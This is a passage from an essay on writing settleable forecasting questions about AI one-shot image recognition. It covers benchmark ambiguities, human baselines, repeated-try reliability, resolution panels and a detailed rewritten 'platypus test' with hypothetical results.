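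The titles also don't specify whether a system may look at all the queries together. PT-MAP does this and assumes that each class has the same number of queries. Without extra data, it had scored about 14 points higher than a method that classified each query separately. The records of 84.8% and 86.1% therefore probably came from batch methods too. If so, forecasters were partly predicting how well systems could exploit the make-up of the test.

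Most people looked up such records on Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark scores from published papers. It closed in 2025. Forecasting on the December 2026 question had ended that April, so forecasters probably didn't expect the site to close.

Successor sites are an imperfect replacement. Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on Mini-Imagenet 10-way (1-shot)*, which volunteers built from the old site's archive, has a column showing whether each system used extra data, and the top two entries are both marked yes. Readers can see that a system used extra data, but not whether that data included the test classes.

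CodeSOTA's *Few-Shot Learning* lists a 5-way 5-shot score of 95.3% for the system by Hu and colleagues, with the year 2026. That figure matches their one-shot result from 2022, and their five-shot result was 98.4%. Someone who relied on this page to settle a one-shot question would miss the score.

The accuracy of the forecast of 90.5% for December 2026 depends much more on how strictly the judge applies the restriction on extra data than on how good machines have become at one-shot learning. If extra data is excluded, the record would have to rise by 4.4 points in two years to reach 90.5%, after rising only 1.3 points in the nearly three years from January 2022 to December 2024. If extra data is allowed, systems already passed 90.5% in 2022.

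### Predictions that were hard to mark

Some predictions are hard to judge, even for the person who made them. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) assessed predictions he had made a year earlier. He had put a 70% chance on something "really impressive" happening in transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to learn another more quickly.

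Brundage had tried to make this testable by accepting any one of four kinds of evidence: a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, a keynote talk about the achievement at a major conference, wide coverage in the technology press, or the agreement of seven out of ten experts chosen by someone else. In the end, Brundage consulted one expert, Sebastian Ruder, who saw significant progress but doubted that researchers would agree on any particular achievement. Brundage marked the prediction false and called it under-specified.

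Another prediction, which looked much more exact, gave a 70% chance that a new agent would match the Atari score of an earlier one, A3C, with 5% as much data. The best candidate was an agent called Rainbow. But 5% of A3C's data was hard to work out because the available papers didn't clearly report how many frames of play A3C had used.

Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari agents who helped judge the prediction, first assumed that A3C had used 320 million frames. Rainbow would then have needed 7% to 8% as much data, and the prediction would have narrowly failed. After comparing graphs from several papers, Bellemare estimated that A3C had used about a billion frames, which made the prediction true. Brundage also marked it true, but his calculation used 5% of the 200 million frames in Rainbow's own training run.

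The verdict on a forecast can also depend on whether the forecast limits resources. Brundage gave an 80% chance that the best median Atari score would be between 300% and 500% of the human level by the end of 2017. An agent called Ape-X reached 434%, so the prediction came true, but Ape-X used far more computing power and experience than earlier agents. Among agents that used resources similar to those of 2016 agents, the best score Brundage knew of was Rainbow's 223%, so the forecast would have been false if it had required similar resources.

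### Limits on exam papers and hours of play

In one of Metaculus's most popular questions about AI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, forecasters predict when a system will pass a specific set of tests, although people often quote the answer as a forecast of general AI. Two of the tests limit what the system may learn from. In late 2024, the median date from 1,554 forecasters was December 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2025 to October 2029.

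One test requires the system to score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. It may train on other mathematics problems if they are "arguably distinct" from SAT exams, but it is unclear whether practice questions written in the style of the SAT would qualify.

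This limit is very hard to check. Web data probably contains many more than ten SAT exams, often broken up into single questions on practice sites, and AI companies rarely publish their training data. A model that gets every question right could still fail to qualify because it trained on too many exams. A judge has no good way to confirm that a large model meets the limit unless its developer removes the exams from the training data and shows that it has done so.

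The other test is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system has to learn to explore all 24 rooms using the screen and the standard controls, with less than 100 hours of play. That is about 5.4 million steps, or 300 times the budget in the Atari milestone, which is generous for a game in which rewards are rare. The limit is also much easier to check than the number of exam papers, because a tester can count the hours. It is unclear from the wording whether a model may have read a walkthrough beforehand, which could greatly reduce the play it needs.

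## Writing a low-data claim that can be settled

A claim about one-shot learning can rest on a benchmark score that anyone can look up, or on a description of the ability that someone has to judge. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls a question ambiguous if it's unclear how to settle it, and misaligned if its wording can lead to an answer to a different question from the one the writer meant to ask. Fixing one fault often causes the other. "Will a system score 95% on miniImageNet?" is easy to settle once the writer has defined what counts as extra data, but it's misaligned because a system can reach 95% on classes it already knows. The platypus test describes the right ability, but it's ambiguous because most of the test is undefined.

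Gil's example of misalignment is a prediction market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the market's rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The department never confirmed the launch, so the market settled on "no".

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* suggest imagining a clairvoyant who can see the future but knows nothing about the writer's intentions, and asking whether this person could say if the conditions came true. For the platypus test, the clairvoyant would need to know which people and photographs to use and how close the scores must be. Metaculus and Gil both recommend replacing a vague question with several precise ones. For one-shot learning, these could cover invented objects, newly described species and a standard benchmark. Any differences between the answers would help show what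 the machine can do.

### New classes and closed models

An existing dataset is free and allows comparison with older systems, but current models have probably seen its classes. Newly described species are closest to the platypus example, but they are scarce, and probably few of those that Ogata and colleagues collected have the dozens of field photographs needed for a test with varied scenes. Researchers can photograph purpose-made objects in many different places, but the objects aren't alive.

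If a claim will be settled years from now, naming the test classes in it reveals them in advance. It is better to specify how to create the classes and to require that the system be fixed before anyone creates them. Nobody then has to search the training data for the new objects, because they did not exist when the system was trained.

Creating the test classes after the model is trained matters most for closed models, whose developers keep the training data and weights secret. Otherwise, the tester must trust the developer's stated cutoff date, ask the developer to search the data, or pay an auditor to search it under a confidentiality agreement. A search can miss pictures, and a model may receive further training after its stated cutoff. Creating the classes later avoids both problems, but the tester still relies on the developer not to change the model. The tester should record the exact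 model version and use each set of photographs only once, since running a hosted model on them sends them to its developer.

It makes sense to permit practice on similar invented objects, because the original milestone allows training on other objects and an outsider couldn't enforce a ban on a closed model.

### The example, scenes and decoys

The tester should pick examples at random from a set of ordinary photographs and give different participants different examples. The question should also state whether the system gets a description, labelled negatives or all the test photographs at once.

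Most photographs without the new object should show a different invented object as a decoy, sometimes a very similar one. If the new object is the only strange thing in any photograph, a system can succeed by flagging whatever looks strange, without using the example.

Human scores depend heavily on how similar the objects are. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, tested 134 online participants on computer-generated objects. People saw five images of each of five classes and one image of a sixth, then sorted new images into the six classes. They were right about the sixth class 95.8% of the time when the classes looked very different and 70.4% when they looked alike. A simple classifier built on a pretrained network scored 54.4% and 36.7%. A fixed pass mark of 80% would therefore be below the human score in the first condition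 and above it in the second.

A test's correct answers should not depend on opinion. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony and moral permissibility. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. Asking whether an object is in a photograph avoids this problem when the person who took the photograph also placed the object, because that person knows the answer.

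### The human group

Many benchmark papers give too little detail to reproduce their human scores. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports on tests with questions about images. Just over half had no human score, and another 28% gave one without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit.

Kang and colleagues then gave people the same 960 questions under different conditions. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first group and only six beat the second. If a writer leaves out the viewing conditions, readers could be unable to tell whether the other seven models beat people.

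They recommend showing the question first and letting people take their time. People should also be able to zoom in when small details matter. On one benchmark with tiny targets in large pictures, people scored 60.6% even under the best of the four conditions, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. The two tests used different question sets and answer formats, but the fixed display size probably explains much of the gap.

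*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, covers the other details to publish: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the tester recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the machine's. Cowley and colleagues also advise against including members of the research team. They excluded anyone who had done one of their laboratory's earlier tasks, a sensible rule when the objects are supposed to be new.

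### The margin and repeated tries

The writer has to choose a measure and a margin, and decide whether only the observed difference or its whole confidence interval must lie within that margin. For a claim of parity, the whole interval must lie within it. If many systems are tested, each has a separate chance of passing by luck.

A model with a high average score can also be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right on all 16 tries at a family, four for each prompt, their average fell to 86%.

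Kelly and colleagues estimated this from six runs of each prompt. If *c* of the six are right, the chance that four runs picked at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With five right answers out of six, this gives 5/15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of the four prompts' scores, so one slip in 24 runs can reduce it from 100% to 33%.

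If errors were spread at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right in 61% of families. The real scores are higher because errors cluster on certain prompts. The number of tries also changes how far apart models appear. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind over 16.

People had one try at each original prompt and got 90.8% right. Nobody tested them on the variants or repeated a prompt, so we don't know how they would do over 16 tries. A claim about matching people requires testing the human group on repeats too. Two tries at slightly different photographs of each scene would be a reasonable compromise, because people get tired and start to remember their answers.

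### Who runs the test, and what happens if the source disappears

Developers can run the test for the least money, but they have an interest in the result, so an independent laboratory is a better choice if someone agrees to pay for it in advance. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to settle, so Metaculus would need an outside body to run the test and publish a result. Its *Question Approval Checklist* allows a third party to settle a question, but not the question's author or other forecasters.

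Kelly and colleagues work at Google, and a Google model graded the answers in their exam. That could favour Google's models, although OpenAI's came first and second. Kelly and colleagues published 112 prompts and kept the other 432 private. Private questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. If a test is run only once, the people running it can avoid this trade-off by publishing everything afterwards.

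A claim can become impossible to settle if its data source fails. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. In a sample of 100 questions written by the paper's own AI system, a human checker annulled three, all because the required data were unavailable, in one case due to a US government shutdown.

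Metaculus advises question writers to name a fallback in case their chosen source becomes unavailable. By default, Metaculus looks for the true answer, unless the writer wants to know what one source will report. A poor fallback can be worse than none. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on settling forecasts, warns against rules such as using the last published value if a source closes. For a question about a benchmark record, that rule would give a clear answer but ignore all later progress. A better fallback is a second laboratory that will run the same test.

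### The platypus test, rewritten

An example question could be titled "Will an AI system recognise new kinds of object from one photograph as well as typical adults do, in a test in October 2028?" Nobody has agreed to run this test.

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| System | Up to five systems enter. Their developers fix the versions by June 1, 2028. The system with the highest balanced accuracy in a practice round with ten other invented kinds takes the test. |
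| Earlier training | Anything before June 1, 2028. No web access or human help during the test. |
| Classes | 60 kinds of invented animal, in 20 groups of three look-alikes. Designers start work after June 1, 2028, and make three physical models of each kind, differing in size, pose and colouring. |
| Example | One photograph of one model, with a made-up name and no description or labelled negatives. The laboratory takes ten such photographs of each kind, in other places and with another camera. The system may make altered copies. |
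| Scenes with the animal | 20 for each kind, showing the other two models. Three each feature an unseen side, long distance, dusk, an animal half hidden, clutter and an unusual background. Two are easy. |
| Scenes without it | 100 for each kind: 40 with its look-alikes, 40 with other invented animals and 20 with no invented animal. |
| Repeats | Two photographs of every scene, taken one step apart. |
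| People | 600 adults from the general public, ten for each kind. Each gets a different example and 12 of the 120 scenes, chosen at random, for 24 photographs in all. |
| Human conditions | The example stays on screen. People can zoom in and take up to a minute per photograph. They get no feedback. Pay is $15 an hour, plus 10 cents for each right answer. The laboratory replaces anyone who fails more than one of four attention checks. |
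| Task | Say whether the named animal is in the photograph. The system gets each person's example and photographs, in the same order, and can't change earlier answers. |
| Check on prior knowledge | Another 120 adults and the system take the test without the example. If either scores above 65% balanced accuracy, the test is void. |
| Accuracy | On the first photograph of each scene, the system's balanced accuracy is at most 3 points below people's. |
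| False alarms | On the same photographs, the system's false-alarm rate is at most 2 points above people's. |
| Consistency | Balanced accuracy is at most 5 points below people's when a scene counts as right only if both answers are right. |
| Uncertainty | For each of these three measures, the one-sided 95% confidence limit must lie within the margin. The laboratory calculates it by resampling whole kinds. |
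| Result | A named laboratory with no financial ties to AI developers publishes all photographs and answers by November 30, 2028. "Yes" requires all three measures to pass. |
| Fallback | If the test is void or doesn't take place, a second named laboratory runs it with new animals by June 30, 2029. If that fails too, the question is annulled. |

The limit is 65% because someone who has not seen the example can still reach a balanced accuracy of 60% by flagging every invented animal. This finds all the targets but also flags 80 of the 100 scenes without the target. Anyone who scores much higher without the example must have another source of information.

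Suppose people find 90% of the animals and wrongly flag 2% of the other scenes. If answers about the same kind of animal have a correlation (ρ) of 0.05, the parity calculation shows that an equally good system tested on 7,200 scenes has roughly a 90% chance of meeting the accuracy and false-alarm conditions. Tightening the false-alarm margin to one percentage point would require about four times as many kinds of animal to keep the same chance.

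### Three invented results

| Measure | People | Clear pass | Clear fail | Too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals found | 90% | 93% | 79% | 97% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 1.5% | 6% | 7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94% | 95.8% | 86.5% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy, both answers right | 91% | 93% | 80% | 91% |
| Answer to the question | – | Yes | No | No |

With these numbers, the confidence limits are roughly 1.5 points from the observed difference in balanced accuracy and one to two points from the observed difference in false alarms. The first system passes easily. The second is 7.5 points below people in balanced accuracy, so it clearly fails even after allowing for the uncertainty.

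The third system beats people on balanced accuracy and equals them on consistency. Out of every hundred animals, it finds seven more than people do, which outweighs its extra false alarms because balanced accuracy weights scenes with and without the animal equally. In a search of 10,000 photographs, ten of which show the animal, it would wrongly flag about 700, while a typical person would wrongly flag about 200. Without the separate limit on false alarms, the answer would have been "yes".

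### What the rewritten question leaves to judgement

- The designers decide how alike the look-alikes are. Cowley and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could change the human score by 25 points, and it may affect the machine differently.
- The laboratory decides what counts as dusk, clutter or an unusual background.
- "The general public" could mean people in one country or several, and online volunteers may be better than average at this sort of task.
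- Someone has to decide whether a system that calls on other models is a single system, and whether a developer's small repair after June 1 makes it a new version.
- Some breaches will be minor. If two of the 60 kinds turn out to resemble an existing toy, the laboratory could remove them or void the test.
- A sculpted animal does not run, swim or get wet fur. A system could pass and still do worse than people with a living platypus.

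The last point is a drawback of making the question precise. A companion question about newly described species would reduce this drawback, but it would have fewer scenes and allow less control over what the machine has seen.

### A panel or fixed rules

A named panel of experts could handle the remaining doubts by deciding whether a result meets the intention behind the question. The panel could accept a convincing test that used 58 kinds instead of 60, or reject a system that had found a trick nobody foresaw. It could also address the original meaning of "feasible" by judging whether a leading laboratory could have passed a test that nobody ran. Fixed rules can't do this. The longer a question runs, the more likely something unexpected will happen, so the case for a panel is stronger for a question about 2040 than for one about 2028.

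The argument against using a panel is that forecasters then have to predict its verdict as well as the technology. Gil describes a bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. The two sides needed an arbiter, who was still unsure of the verdict after giving it. Panel members may also have friends at the companies involved, or have publicly said that machines will never manage the task. An expert who has seen the scores can also easily find a reason to call a test unfair.

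It is hard to say how often experts would disagree. Levermore and Alexander agreed on nearly all the tasks from the 2016 survey, but most of those were clear-cut. In the comments on *Systematizing Epistemics*, its author proposes that intention should decide the result only when the wording is ambiguous. A commenter replies that forecasters often disagree about whether the wording is clear.

An AI system could apply the rules more cheaply than a panel. Bosse and colleagues' system settled 96 of 100 questions correctly, but two of its four errors were failures to annul a question. Deciding whether a test is valid takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether to annul a question, so such a system is poorly suited to doing it without human review.

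For the rewritten platypus test, it is probably best to use the scores to determine whether the machine passed and a panel to judge whether the test was valid. Before forecasting opens, the published question would name three panelists, none of whom works for or invests in an AI developer, and include their rulings on a few hypothetical breaches. After the test, the panel would receive the photographs and a record of how the laboratory ran it, but not the scores. The panel would have 14 days to declare the test valid or void by majority vote and publish its reasons. The laboratory would release the scores only after that, and the panel could not change the margins.
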